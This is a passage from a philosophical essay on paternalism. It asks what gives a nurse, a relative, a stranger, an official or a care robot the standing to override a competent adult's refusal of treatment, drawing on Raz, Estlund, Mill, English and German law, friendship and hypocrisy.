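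Raz also says that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to the people under it. Kirby asks whether this means that they must reliably believe that the authority meets the other conditions. People don't need this belief just to act as they should, since fear of punishment can make them do that. Kirby suggests that Raz wants people to improve their conduct intentionally, by using their own judgement to recognise whom they should follow. But he finds that Raz seems not to require the belief elsewhere, and argues that Raz must choose between these positions. If the belief is necessary, authority is compatible with relying on one's own judgement, but the service conception no longer supports Raz's perfectionist government, which acts on true views about the good even when some citizens hold false ones.

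If Ana must be able to recognise who deserves her deference, a robot's superior accuracy gives it no authority over her until she can find out about it. The service conception is then mainly an account of when Ana should defer. It provides much less justification for the robot to decide for her if she has considered its record and still refuses.

### Why an expert is not yet a boss

Stephen Darwall thinks that Raz's first condition can be met without creating any authority. McBride (2011) sets out Darwall's counterexample in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*. Darwall has reason to save for retirement. He would save more wisely if he followed a financial expert's directives, and he has no sufficient reason not to follow them. Yet this does not give the expert the standing to order him to invest. If he ignores her, he may be foolish, but he has not violated a right of hers to be obeyed.

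Darwall (2011) argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that the benefits of deferring to someone are "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. They show that it would be wise to treat an expert's directives as binding, but to show that the expert has authority, we would need grounds for thinking that others are answerable to her. For the same reason, the authority Darwall gives Ana over her own treatment cannot rest only on her good judgement.

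Raz agrees that the financial expert has no practical authority but denies that she meets his condition. He says she has authority about what to believe. Once she has told Darwall which fund is best, he ought to believe her, and if he does, he knows as well as she does what he should do. He then gains nothing further by treating her advice as an order. McBride reconstructs two principles behind this reply. The first is that an instruction fails the normal justification thesis if, once it has been given, both parties know the same thing about the matter. The second is that an expert has authority only if the other person can know that the expert knows better.

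The reply saves Raz's theory from the counterexample but somewhat weakens the argument from competence. The nurse can pass on her knowledge of insulin, and once Ana has listened and believed her, the nurse's expertise gives her no further basis for commanding Ana. Traffic law is different because the legislator's directive creates the pattern that makes one side of the road safe, rather than reporting which side was already the right one. A hospital's rota for giving injections might have authority for a similar reason, but a claim that insulin is good for diabetics would not.

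In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from knowing better to having authority the expert/boss fallacy. He asks the person claiming to rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which ones are better, but he denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule. He holds that all reasonable, or in his term "qualified," points of view must be able to accept the justification for ruling people, and he expects people with such views to disagree about who the experts are.

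A defender of competence can answer that this asks for too much, because the nurse might claim only permission to help, not authority over Ana. Someone can pull away the arm of Conly's man with the antifreeze without having authority over him. This is a fair reply when the person is confused about what is happening, because stopping him then overrides his own authority only slightly, if at all. But when Ana refuses with full knowledge, the nurse has to show why the permission to help survives her refusal, and being right about insulin doesn't show that.

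### Competence as a threshold or a comparison

Under the accuracy test, whether Ana is competent to decide depends on how well others would decide for her. However well she chooses, someone may choose better, and if the stakes are high enough, even a small advantage justifies overriding her. Suppose she is right 97 per cent of the time, an infallible being is available, the stakes are 1,000 units and being overridden still does her 20 units of harm. The expected gain from letting the being decide is 30 units, which exceeds the harm, so the being should take over. Very few adults would keep control of their most important decisions under this test.

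Daniel Wikler raised this difficulty in a 1979 article about people with mild intellectual disabilities. Adults of average intelligence restrict such people's freedom for their own good. If greater intelligence entitles them to do this, then exceptionally gifted people seem entitled to restrict everyone else. The obvious reply is to treat competence as a threshold, as a driving licence does. Anyone who passes the test may drive, and a racing driver has no right to take over just because he would handle the car better.

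Wikler doubted that this makes ordinary adults safe, because the threshold depends on how difficult life is. In a later chapter that Hanson (2009) quotes in *Future Incompetence*, he observes that people who manage well on certain farms become incompetent when they move to the city. The abler majority has arranged the city to suit itself, and it restricts the liberty of those who cannot cope in order to protect them from dangers that its arrangements have created. Wikler concludes that if some people enhanced their intelligence and rebuilt society to match, they would be entitled to take away everyone else's rights with humanitarian intent.

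Hanson also asks whether we would object to such guardians on principle or only because we would be under their care. He turns this into a test for paternalists: anyone who thinks that a superior mind justifies ruling other people's lives should be willing to be ruled by greatly enhanced minds in the future. A consistent paternalist could accept this, so the test does not refute paternalism, but it does show that paternalists cannot assume they will always be the abler party.

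*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) offers a classical liberal reply, on which competent people may restrict the liberty of incompetent people for their own good, but cognitively enhanced people may not do the same to people of normal ability. But Wikler argues that the enhanced could make ordinary adults incompetent by changing what a person has to be able to do. To answer this, liberals would also have to limit how far an abler group may make life harder and then use the resulting incompetence to justify paternalism.

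It is uncertain whether there is any such limit. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* notes that we already run political institutions too complex for some people with cognitive disabilities to take part in, and that we usually think we have the right to do so. If we do, beings capable of far more sophisticated cooperation might have the right to introduce arrangements that effectively excluded ordinary adults. But a right to build a complicated system need not include a right to make other people's decisions within it. Suppose enhanced doctors devised a treatment that required a hundred difficult choices a day, and Ana could not manage them alone. The doctors could take the choices away from her, or they could offer her an adviser or keep a simpler treatment available. If an adviser or a simpler treatment would work, Ana's inability to manage the new treatment alone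 does not justify taking over her decisions.

### Where the threshold should be

The placement of a threshold also needs a justification. Den Hartogh distinguishes how competent someone is, which is a fact about her abilities, from whether she is competent *enough* to decide. The second question concerns how much ability we should require before her decision has authority, and measuring her ability more carefully will not settle that.

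He considers the proposal that we should let a person decide once we have more reason to trust her assessment of her interests than our own. This is the accuracy test with no weight given to what she loses by being overridden. He rejects it because it would let others step in whenever they were sure she was about to harm herself. Deciding for herself protects her self-respect and social status and preserves trust between patient and doctor, even if it does not lead to better decisions.

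Ignoring welfare does not produce a satisfactory threshold either. Den Hartogh argues that if all that matters is that people govern their own lives, anyone who can tell the options apart and choose between them should qualify as competent. That standard is far below the one doctors and courts apply. He concludes that the higher standard already reflects other considerations, such as the risk of the choice, how well it fits the person's lasting values and how invasive the interference would be. He would weigh them all openly and give up the sharp distinction between soft and hard paternalism.

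Many clinicians require more competence for a riskier choice, much as Feinberg required a riskier choice to be more voluntary. The bioethicist Mark Wicclair objects that this could make a patient competent to accept a treatment but incompetent to refuse it. Den Hartogh partly agrees, because having authority over a choice means that one's decision counts whichever way it goes. If Ana is not competent enough to refuse insulin, she is not competent enough to accept it, and someone else must consent even if she changes her mind. But the standard can rise with the risk, as long as the same standard applies to accepting and refusing. A doctor who questions Ana's capacity only after she refuses, and would have accepted her consent without question, should at least accept that if she is not competent to refuse, her consent would not count either.

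*Autonomy and Settling* (Terlazzo 2015) raises a further problem with using autonomy to explain why adults are exempt from paternalism. The threshold of autonomy has to be low to protect most adults, but such a modest ability may seem too slight to explain so strong an exemption, especially as many older children have it too. A more impressive ability might explain the exemption, but many adults would then lose it. The paper proposes to justify the exemption by well-being instead, in particular by the value of settling, which is roughly the good of having fixed on certain projects and commitments and being able to build a life around them. Adults have usually settled in this way and children usually have not, so interfering with an adult tends to do a kind of damage that interfering with a child does not.

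This approach gives ordinary adults some protection from far abler beings, because the value of a settled life does not depend on how able the person living it is. A brilliant guardian who overturned Ana's plans would disrupt them as much as a stupid one. The approach would protect her refusal better if she had arranged her remaining years around it than if she had decided last night. Its weakness is that the protection is based on well-being, so a large enough gain in well-being can outweigh it. In the accuracy test, settling makes *C* larger, but the stakes could still exceed it.

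### Mill's despots and who judged them

*Can identity-relative paternalism shift the focus from the principle of autonomy?* (2023) calls Mill's principle of liberty almost axiomatic in bioethics, but Mill applied it only to members of "a civilised community." In *On Liberty* he wrote that "despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians," provided the despot aims to improve them and the means used actually do so. He thought liberty applied only once a people could improve through free and equal discussion, and that until then they should obey an Akbar or a Charlemagne, if they were lucky enough to find one.

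This is a threshold view, but Mill applied the threshold to whole peoples, so an Indian lawyer who reasoned better than the officials governing him still fell below it. Mill himself worked for the East India Company, which governed much of India, from 1823 until the British Crown took over in 1858, a year before *On Liberty* appeared. British officials and a Parliament for which Indians could not vote decided whether a people had reached the threshold and whether British rule was improving them.

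Some of those who judged had little basis for doing so. In 1835 the historian and politician Thomas Macaulay, who sat on the governing council in Calcutta, recommended spending public money on education in English instead of in Sanskrit and Arabic. He admitted that he could read neither language, but claimed that a single shelf of a good European library was worth all the literature of India and Arabia, and cited the agreement of European scholars as evidence.

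Mill saw part of this problem. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that foreigners govern a country badly because they do not share its people's feelings and cannot judge from their own reactions how those people will react to a measure. He took this as a reason to leave India to trained administrators rather than politicians in London. It is also a reason to doubt that the administrators knew Indians' good better than Indians did. With the figures used earlier, an official who puts his accuracy at 0.95 will calculate a benefit of 5 from taking over. If his accuracy is really 0.85, he does 5 units of harm each time and cannot detect it from his calculation.

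Estlund has a related worry about rule by the educated. Even if education improves judgement, educated people may share biases of class or race that cancel the advantage and that nobody has yet identified. An intervener's confidence is poor evidence that it judges well, because the same biases could affect both its decisions and its assessment of them.

One person can sometimes judge another's good better than she does, and colonial history does not disprove this. The nurse, for example, knows more about insulin than Ana. But the nurse's record can be compared with other nurses' records, and Ana can ask about it, dispute it or go elsewhere. The Company's subjects had no comparable way to test its claims or to leave its rule. If Raz is right that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to those under it, the Company would have lacked authority over them even where its officials were correct.

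## Relationships, roles and permission as grounds, and how standing is lost

Ana's sister may be no better than a stranger at judging whether Ana should take insulin, but still have a better claim to interfere. If so, that claim must come from her relationship to Ana or from something Ana has done. Philosophers have considered parenthood, friendship, professional office and permission given in advance as possible grounds for such a claim. These grounds arise in different ways and have different limits, and someone who has one can lose it by behaving badly.

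### Parents

In the seventeenth century, Robert Filmer defended the divine right of kings by treating royal power as a kind of fatherly power. As Grill recounts, Filmer claimed that a "right of fatherhood" had passed down from Adam to the kings and princes of his own day. On this view, fathering people creates a right to rule them that continues after they grow up.

John Locke replied in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that begetting a child gives nobody such a power. Parents have authority because someone must look after children until they can look after themselves. Mothers have this authority as much as fathers, and it lasts only until the child can reason well enough to live under the law unaided. It also depends on providing care, so a father who stops looking after his child loses it, and a foster-father who takes in an abandoned child acquires it. When Ana was four, her mother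 could make her take insulin. Her mother may love her just as much today, but she no longer has that authority because Ana no longer needs it.

Locke's account does not settle which adult should care for a child. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, in *Family Values* (2014), base their answer on the value of the parent-child relationship. Children need a loving adult with authority over them, and many adults have a strong interest in being that adult, because no other relationship offers the same mixture of intimacy and responsibility. Parents who do the job well enough may therefore keep it, even if someone else would do it better. Their authority extends only as far as the relationship requires. They may read their children bedtime stories, even if this gives the children an advantage over others, but the relationship does not give them a right to buy their children places at an elite school.

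Anca Gheaus objects to counting the adult's interest at all. In *The Best Available Parent* (2021), she argues that nobody may sacrifice a child's interests so that an adult can enjoy raising the child, and that the right to parent should therefore go to whoever would serve the child best. She softens this conclusion by noting that a newborn already has a relationship with the woman who carried her, and that this relationship deserves protection. Without a qualification like this, her view would have the same problem as the accuracy test, under which the nurse lost her standing as soon as the hospital bought a better machine.

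Gheaus can appeal to competence more safely than a defender of that test can, because somebody has to decide for a small child and the only question is who. Nobody has to decide for Ana, so even if one person would decide better than another, that gives neither of them a reason to decide for her.

### Friends and partners

Friends may ring late at night, ask personal questions and borrow things without asking. Tsai argues in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships* that friends and partners may also do some things for our own good that other people may not. His examples are hiding a friend's cigarettes, throwing away a credit card offer addressed to a partner, and swapping the cardigan in a spouse's suitcase for a blazer just before a job interview.

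Tsai thinks paternalism offends people because it shows distrust of their competence, or because it takes over something that is theirs to control. Closeness can weaken both complaints. We let our friends see our fears and weaknesses, so a friend who acts on them is responding to something we chose to show her. People who are close may also share a project, such as raising children. Each parent then has a stake in whether the other drinks too much, and an outsider does not.

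Being better informed does not seem enough to give friends their standing. If a stranger had read Ana's diary and knew her as well as her sister does, his knowledge would make him seem more intrusive. Tsai also rejects the idea that friends have tacitly consented to interference, and borrows an example from the philosopher David Owens. Two colleagues take the bus home together, chat and do each other small favours, and after a while they are friends who owe each other help, though neither ever promised anything.

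In *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, Bengtson and Midtgaard dispute the idea that intimacy makes paternalism less wrong. They grant for argument's sake that we have stronger reasons to promote the good of people close to us. But therapists and paramedics also have stronger reasons than strangers to protect the people in their care, so this is not unique to intimacy. A strong duty to help someone also does not show that paternalism is a permissible way to help them. And closeness may also strengthen the duty to respect a person's choices. You might, for example, be more annoyed if your partner signed you up for a gym than if your doctor did. Bengtson and Midtgaard suspect that paternalism seems less wrong between intimates because people picture cases that involve consent, a joint project or a need to coordinate.

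Midtgaard has since moved closer to Tsai's view. Munch and Midtgaard explain Marc's licence to hide Sarah's bottle opener with Margaret Gilbert's idea of a joint commitment, which two people undertake together as a body. In their illustration, Michael and Margaret agree to go for a walk. If Margaret strides ahead, Michael can demand that she wait. If he stumbles, she owes him help, and he may have to accept it or call off the walk. A stranger who saw him struggling would have to ask before helping.

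The content of a joint commitment determines what it permits. Two people who are committed only to a weekly game of squash have no standing to ask about each other's marriages. Marc and Sarah are committed to a close relationship, and her drinking threatens it. When Marc hides the opener, he carries out a plan that Sarah helped to create, so she has less ground to complain that he has overridden her will. He would have a much weaker case for interfering with her watching a little TikTok each day, even if it annoyed him.

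This account also explains when partners go too far. If Marc tells Sarah to wear something less revealing to a nightclub, he has probably misread what they are committed to. Munch and Midtgaard describe another couple, Mio, who wants to be an artist, and Noah, who thinks she should study law. If they have the kind of relationship in which each helps to shape the other's values, Noah might be allowed to nudge her, but it is hard to imagine that he could ever be allowed to apply for law classes on her behalf. A couple's commitments can even make interference harder to justify for a partner than for a stranger. If two partners have agreed never to interfere for each other's good, one of them cannot easily justify stopping the other from walking onto a damaged bridge, although a passer-by could.

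A practical weakness of the account is that Marc needs to be right about what he and Sarah are committed to, yet he acts on his own interpretation when they disagree. The account also supports Ana's sister less than it supports Marc. If the two women have managed Ana's diabetes together for years, the sister may have some licence to remind her about it or to lock away the sweets. But Ana has given up their shared plan, not just lapsed from it, and Munch and Midtgaard accept that a joint commitment may not survive a deep disagreement about ends.

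Ellen Fox's dissertation, *Moral Issues in Friendship* (1991), draws on Kant and Montaigne to suggest that friends tend to merge their identities, and argues that we must revise some common moral concepts if we value this unity. If Ana and her sister were partly one self, her sister's guidance would be a little like Ana guiding herself. But people merge only in part. Even if her sister shares Ana's hopes, only Ana will feel the needle and have to live with the treatment afterwards.

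Baumann and Betzler (2025), in *Paternalism in Friendship*, hold that in typical cases, reasons unrelated to the friendship settle whether an intervention is permissible, and the friendship only makes it morally better or worse. On their view, if it is wrong for the stranger to inject Ana, the sister's love will not normally make it right for the sister to do so, though it may make the act more forgivable or more hurtful.

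The examples suggest that both sides are partly right, because friendship may give people permission for small intrusions but not large ones. Closeness seems to affect permissibility in the cases involving bottle openers, cardigans and junk mail. Its effect is much harder to detect when the intervention involves force, a needle or a decision about whether to go on living.

In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), Tsai argues that even giving someone reasons can be paternalistic if the adviser is motivated by distrust of the other person's agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on matters that are the other person's to manage. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees that some advice is objectionable, but holds that it is wrong because it is contrary to the person's will, rather than because it undermines the value of the person's life, as Tsai thinks.

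Suppose Ana's sister brings her a leaflet about insulin because she thinks Ana can't have thought the matter through. On Tsai's explanation, Ana may have grounds for complaint even before she has told anyone to leave her alone. On the rival explanation, much depends on whether Ana is willing to talk about it. The rival explanation seems to fit ordinary friendship better, since a question Ana once welcomed can become meddling after she asks her sister to drop the subject.

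Tsai sets a further limit based on equality. Someone who keeps being rescued can come to depend on the rescuer and stop feeling like her equal. Friends can tolerate this if the help goes both ways over time. If Ana's sister always manages Ana and would never let Ana manage her, she has begun to act more like a parent than a friend.

An intervention can also damage the friendship that was supposed to justify it. Munch and Midtgaard credit Carl Fox with this point and illustrate it with the film *Leaving Las Vegas*, in which Ben goes to the city to drink himself to death. Sera becomes close to him and accepts his plan. If she then tried to stop him drinking, she would, in a sense, do something worse than a stranger who tried the same thing. Ana's sister would be in Sera's position if she had promised to respect Ana's decision and then came to Ana's room at night with a syringe.

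### Professionals and guardians

A friendship is between two particular people, but a professional role can pass from one person to another. When the night nurse relieves the day nurse, she takes on the same duties to the same patients without having met any of them. The role does not depend on her feelings, because her employer creates it by appointing her and the patients accept her by accepting treatment.

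The role gives the nurse broad permission to speak. She may ask Ana about her weight or drinking and tell her bluntly what will happen without insulin. She also has a duty to make sure Ana has understood. But her role in treating competent patients rests on their consent, so it cannot easily license her to ignore that consent. Bengtson and Midtgaard's therapist has stronger reasons than a stranger to protect a suicidal patient, but these reasons do not determine which means she may use.

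Guardians, unlike nurses, may decide for someone. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 limits this power narrowly. Under the Act, Ana could appoint her sister as her attorney for health and welfare. Her sister could then make a decision for Ana only if Ana lacked the capacity to make it herself, and would have to choose in Ana's best interests. Her sister could accept or refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document appointing her expressly gave her that power. If Ana had appointed nobody, a court could appoint a deputy, but it would have to keep the deputy's powers as limited in scope and duration as practicable.

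Ana has capacity tonight, so her sister's appointment as attorney gives her sister no more legal power to inject her than a stranger has. If Ana becomes confused in two days, her sister will gain power over the insulin decision, and will lose it if Ana recovers.

### Permission given in advance

Ana might also give permission directly by asking someone to override her later. Dworkin's consent condition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doesn't specify when the person must have consented, and people sometimes change their minds.

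In the standard example, which Grill discusses, Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens sing without wrecking his ship, so he had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore whatever he said later. When the singing began, he clearly wanted them to untie him. Philosophers usually deny that the sailors acted paternalistically, or else treat this as a special case of "self-paternalism," in which Odysseus restrained himself with other people's help. In medical research, by contrast, a volunteer may withdraw at any time, and nobody may hold her to her earlier consent.

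The two cases probably differ in the quality of the later choice. Odysseus knew in advance that the song would overpower his judgement. A volunteer who wants to leave a study may have learned something about it that she did not know when she signed.

Suppose Ana tells her sister in January to give her insulin if she ever refuses it. In June she refuses. If untreated diabetes has confused her, her sister can act on the January instruction, much as the sailors acted on theirs, and it would be odd to call this paternalism. But if Ana is clear-headed in June, she has as much authority as she had in January, and five more months' experience of treatment. Her refusal withdraws the permission, so her sister would be acting without consent, and therefore paternalistically, if she gave her the insulin anyway.

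Permission can also be too broad to settle particular cases. Grill mentions people who hire a professional to manage their money and can normally dismiss him whenever they like. A person who has appointed a guardian cannot dismiss the guardian once she is incapacitated. Someone who says "look after me if I can't" has agreed to be bound by another person's judgement about matters neither of them foresaw, and she may later dislike what that person decides.

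Munch and Midtgaard's example of Marc and Sarah, in which Marc hides the opener to limit Sarah's drinking, suggests that permission comes in degrees. In one version, Sarah knows how serious her drinking is and recognises that she needs Marc's help, and they find nothing paternalistic or troubling in what he does. In the other, she would resist if she found out. They think Marc may still hide the opener because of the couple's joint commitments, but that something paternalistic remains. If they are right, an act is not paternalistic when the target has given specific permission for it and still endorses that permission. A general permission may leave the act paternalistic but remove much of the objection to it.

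Unlike friendship, permission requires no history between the parties. Ana could give permission to a stranger she met an hour ago, or perhaps to a care robot that could follow the terms.

### What the law requires of someone who acts unasked

Often there is no parent, attorney or earlier instruction to turn to. The House of Lords had to decide what follows in such a case in *F v West Berkshire Health Authority and another* (1989), usually cited as *In re F*. F was 36, had lived in a mental hospital since she was 14, and had the general mental capacity of a child of four or five. She had begun a sexual relationship with another patient, which was voluntary on her part and probably gave her pleasure. Her doctors thought that pregnancy would be disastrous for her because she would not understand it, and that ordinary contraception was unsuitable. Everyone involved agreed that sterilisation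 would be in her best interests.

Nobody had the power to consent for F. Her mother visited regularly and the two were strongly attached, but F was an adult, and in 1960 the courts had lost their power to consent for adults like her. The judges therefore had to decide whether surgeons could lawfully operate on someone when neither she nor anyone else could consent.

Lord Goff held that they could, under a principle of necessity that already protected a man who drags another out of the path of a vehicle. He derived two requirements from older cases, many of them about ships' captains who had to act for distant owners:

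- *Necessity:* there must be a need to act when it is not practicable to communicate with the person.
- *Reasonableness:* the action must be one that a reasonable person would take in all the circumstances, acting in the best interests of the person assisted.

He added that the principle does not justify "officious intervention." People may not step in when someone more appropriate is available and willing to act, or when doing so would go against the known wishes of the person they want to help, to the extent that he can form such wishes rationally.

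Lord Goff required no relationship between the helper and the person helped: "it is the necessity itself which provides the justification." His principle covers a stranger who helps after a road accident, passengers who help one another after a train crash, and a neighbour who comes in to look after someone who has had a stroke. How much a helper may do depends on how long the incapacity will last. A surgeon treating someone knocked unconscious in an accident should do no more than is reasonably required before the patient wakes and can be asked. If the condition is lasting, there is no point in waiting, so the principle covers everything from surgery to help with dressing.

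Lord Goff's rule about more appropriate people makes a person's standing depend on who else is there. A stranger may give first aid until the paramedic arrives and is ready to take over, and must then stand aside. The rule solves a problem that the accuracy test could not. When Ana's sister and the robot were equally accurate, the test let each of them act, and Ana got two doses.

None of the five could rely on this principle to inject Ana tonight, because they can ask her and they know what she will say. If she is unconscious in two days, it will no longer be practicable to ask her, but they will still know that she refused while she was able to think about it. The Mental Capacity Act has since required doctors in England and Wales to obey an advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment if it is valid, applies to the situation, is written, signed and witnessed, and states that it holds even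 if life is at risk. If Ana had only told her sister that she had had enough, whoever decided for her would have to take this into account but might not be bound by it.

The judges in F's case were unwilling to leave a decision to sterilise to competent, well-meaning people. Lord Goff recalled an earlier case in which a highly qualified doctor, supported by a caring mother, had wanted to sterilise a girl who turned out not to need it. He concluded that doctors should, as a matter of practice, ask a court for a declaration before sterilising an adult who cannot consent, and that someone independent should represent her there. The Mental Health Act Commission, a public body that had joined the case, proposed that the court should follow an independent specialist's second opinion if it favoured the operation. Lord Goff refused, saying that a court must weigh expert opinion for itself. Lord Griffiths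 wanted to go further and make it unlawful to sterilise such a woman without the court's approval, but his colleagues did not think they could create that rule.

Civil-law countries approach the same problem through the Roman doctrine of *negotiorum gestio*, the management of another's affairs. Lord Goff observes that the Romans were thinking less of emergencies than of an owner who was away for a long time. A typical modern case is a neighbour who mends a leaking roof while the owner is abroad.

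Under section 677 of the German Civil Code, someone who manages another person's affairs unasked must do so as that person's interests require, with regard to her actual or presumed wishes. He must tell her as soon as he can and, unless delay would be dangerous, wait for her decision. If he acted in line with her interests and wishes, she must repay his expenses. If he should have realised that she would not want him to take over, he is liable for any resulting damage, even if he did the work carefully. The French Civil Code requires that she either not know he is managing her affairs or not oppose it. It also requires him to continue what he has begun until she can take over.

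The English and German rules have different purposes. Lord Goff asked when touching someone without consent is not a wrong, and he put aside the question of payment, while the German rules are largely about who must pay for what. But both look to the interests of the absent or incapable person and give weight to her wishes, and neither requires the intervener to have known her beforehand.

The German rule on liability separates standing from good conduct. A neighbour who mends the roof skilfully can still owe damages because it was not his place to mend it. However, the code lets him disregard the owner's opposition if she would otherwise fail to fulfil, in time, a duty that matters to the public or a legal duty to support someone. This exception protects other people, so it would cover a neighbour who cleared her icy pavement against her wishes to keep passers-by from falling, but not one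 who redecorated her bedroom to cheer her up.

### How standing is lost

Most philosophical work on losing standing is about blame. We often tell people they are in no position to criticise us, because the matter is none of their business or because they have done the same thing themselves. These replies may seem to apply to paternalism as well.

Leo smokes twenty cigarettes a day. One evening he takes a packet from his friend Priya's bag and refuses to give it back, because he is worried about her lungs. Priya tells him he is the last person who should be doing this. She seems to have a point, but it is not obvious what it is.

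On T. M. Scanlon's account of blame in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), standing would come from the relationship between the people involved. Scanlon imagines learning that his close friend Joe joined in when people at a party made cruel jokes about him, and passed on embarrassing secrets. He judges Joe blameworthy if he thinks Joe's attitudes have impaired the friendship, and he blames Joe if he revises his own attitudes accordingly, for instance by no longer confiding in him. People therefore blame each other from within particular relationships, and a stranger who hears about the party cannot respond to Joe as the injured friend can. Scanlon adds that a basic moral relationship exists among people in general, so strangers can still blame each other for some things.

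He explains hypocrisy in the same way. If I have betrayed Joe's secrets as often as he has betrayed mine, I can't present his behaviour as what damaged our trust, because I had already damaged it.

This explanation does not transfer well to Leo. Priya has not wronged him by smoking, and he doesn't claim she has, so he has no grievance for his own smoking to cancel. Scanlon's account does help explain Priya's complaint. Friends expect each other to stay out of each other's bags, and Leo may have impaired the friendship himself by violating that expectation. The account is more useful for working out when a target may blame an intervener than for explaining what entitled the intervener to act.

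Tsai also thinks Scanlon's account of relationships leaves out how friends interact and shape each other over time. Scanlon describes a friendship as a set of intentions and expectations that certain facts about the friends justify. But if Leo and Priya have spent years confiscating each other's cigarettes, that history may have made this permissible between them.

A complaint about meddling, by contrast, does not depend on Leo's own record. In *On Minding Your Own Business* (2011), Linda Radzik asks when people may punish or rebuke others for wrongdoing. She argues against Darwall that members of the moral community do not all have the same standing to hold a given wrongdoer to account. If Priya had lied to her brother, he could demand an apology, but a man at the next table who overheard the story would be meddling if he demanded one on the brother's behalf.

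This complaint applies to paternalism too, and more strongly. When someone has done wrong, other people can at least say that morality is everyone's concern, but Priya's smoking chiefly concerns Priya, so long as she keeps the smoke away from others. The man at the next table has even less business confiscating her cigarettes than demanding an apology for her lie. Leo's friendship with her may make her health partly his business, but it doesn't follow that he may take the cigarettes from her handbag.

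Munch and Midtgaard argue that someone about to step onto a bridge that will collapse cannot credibly tell a stranger who intervenes that it is none of his business, because members of a common moral community owe each other help in such danger. They think a stranger in the park who hides a drinker's bottle opener cannot answer the complaint this way, because nothing urgent is happening. Interfering with someone's cigarettes is closer to the bottle opener case, because the danger is not immediate.

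Priya's actual charge is hypocrisy. R. Jay Wallace, in a 2010 article on hypocrisy and moral address, argued that hypocritical blame offends against people's equality. Someone who blames another person while ignoring the same fault in himself treats his own interests as deserving more protection from criticism than the other person's. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller similarly argue in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018) that the right to blame rests on the equality of persons, so someone unfairly disposed to blame others but not himself rejects the basis of his own right and forfeits it.

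Leo can be unfair in this way without blaming anybody. He keeps the freedom to smoke for himself but takes it away from Priya. If he would be furious with her for throwing out his cigarettes, he is claiming a power over her that he would not let her have over him. Leo's smoking also strengthens Shiffrin's complaint, because he acts as if he were a better judge than Priya of whether to smoke, and his own habit is evidence that he is not.

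But Leo's smoking need not undermine his standing. Suppose he has tried to quit six times and would be grateful if Priya hid his cigarettes. He then isn't claiming a freedom he would deny her, and he may understand better than any doctor what it is like to want to stop and fail. His standing depends on whether he would accept the same treatment, not on whether he smokes. A lifelong non-smoker may fail this test if he gambles in secret and would not let anyone interfere.

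Hypocrisy also seems to matter very little in an emergency. If Priya were about to light a cigarette beside a leaking gas canister, Leo could knock it from her hand even if he had done the same thing the day before. She would still be entitled to ignore a lecture from him afterwards. Rescuing someone requires no response from them, but blaming them means seeking one, such as guilt or an apology, which they can refuse to give a hypocrite.

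The philosopher G. A. Cohen distinguished hypocrisy from complicity in *Casting the First Stone* (2006), an essay about who may condemn terrorists. Others can silence a critic by replying that he has done something just as bad, or that he helped bring about the act he condemns. If Leo gave Priya her first cigarette when they were students and still buys her a packet when he buys his own, he would be badly placed to blame her for smoking.

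Complicity has almost the reverse effect on his reasons to intervene. If Leo helped to create Priya's habit, he owes her more help in ending it than her other friends do, just as someone who has knocked a swimmer into deep water has a special duty to pull her out. His complicity counts against confiscation for a different reason, which is that he has the gentler option of no longer buying her cigarettes. If he takes away a packet he gave her the day before, he overrides her choice without first changing what he does himself.

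The analogy with blame has a more general limit. Many philosophers assume that members of the moral community have standing to blame one another unless they lose it, for example by hypocrisy. With hard paternalism, the presumption is that people lack standing unless something gives it to them. Leo needs some ground for taking Priya's cigarettes before he has any standing to lose, so showing that he is not a hypocrite would only remove one objection. A friend who had never smoked, meddled or bought Priya a packet would still have to justify refusing if she asked for her cigarettes back.

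## Whether intervener and target must share a moral community

Ana's sister, the nurse, the stranger and the official have different relationships to Ana, but each of them can wrong her, owe her an explanation and feel guilty afterwards, and she can do the same to them. A moral community consists of those who can make moral demands on one another and hold one another to them. Membership can't explain why the nurse may do more than the stranger, since both are members. But interveners might still have to be members before their skill, love or office counts toward their standing.

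### Taking part and managing

Much of the recent thinking about moral communities goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*. Strawson begins with how much people mind what others' actions show about their attitudes. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar responses reactive attitudes. They reflect a demand that other people show us some goodwill or regard. We also feel indignation when someone denies this regard to a third person, and guilt when we deny it ourselves.

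Some excuses leave in place our demand that a person show us regard. "He was pushed" means that the man who trod on your hand showed you no disregard. "He's only a child", however, invites us to stop making that demand of him. We then tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude and see the person as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained." This attitude can include pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. You can talk to someone you see this way, and even negotiate with him, but you can only pretend to reason with him. Strawson thinks that to the extent that we see someone this way, we do not see him as a member of the moral community.

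We can also take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults for a while, to rest from the strain of dealing with them or to help us make policy. Strawson mentions handling people in our own interest, in society's, "or even theirs," which comes close to describing paternalism. If the nurse stops arguing with Ana and starts working out when Ana sleeps most deeply, she has begun to handle her. It would then be awkward for the nurse to base her standing on belonging to the same moral community as Ana, since she would be treating Ana as an outsider to it. The two attitudes can coexist, however. The nurse might give the injection, tell Ana in the morning and accept that Ana has every right to be angry.

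The philosopher Gary Watson thinks that the reactive attitudes also give people reasons to act. Ho's *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* quotes a 2014 essay in which Watson argues that sentiments are ways of valuing, and that valuing something means treating certain considerations as reasons. On this reading, our commitment to relationships with others partly defines what counts as a reason for us. If I regard you as someone who can expect goodwill from me, your pain is a reason for me to show concern.

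In Ho's example, Jane falls on some stairs and can't get up for a moment. Charlie, a stranger, sees her and walks away. He may have had no obligation to help, because she could soon manage by herself, but Ho thinks he had a reason to show concern and that she has a reason to resent his indifference. Ho calls Charlie's reason human-relative, because people have it through taking part in relationships governed by reactive attitudes. In another version, Charlie comes over and Jane waves him away. Ho thinks the human-relative reason still favours helping her, although it would be more fitting for Charlie to ask again than to pull her up.

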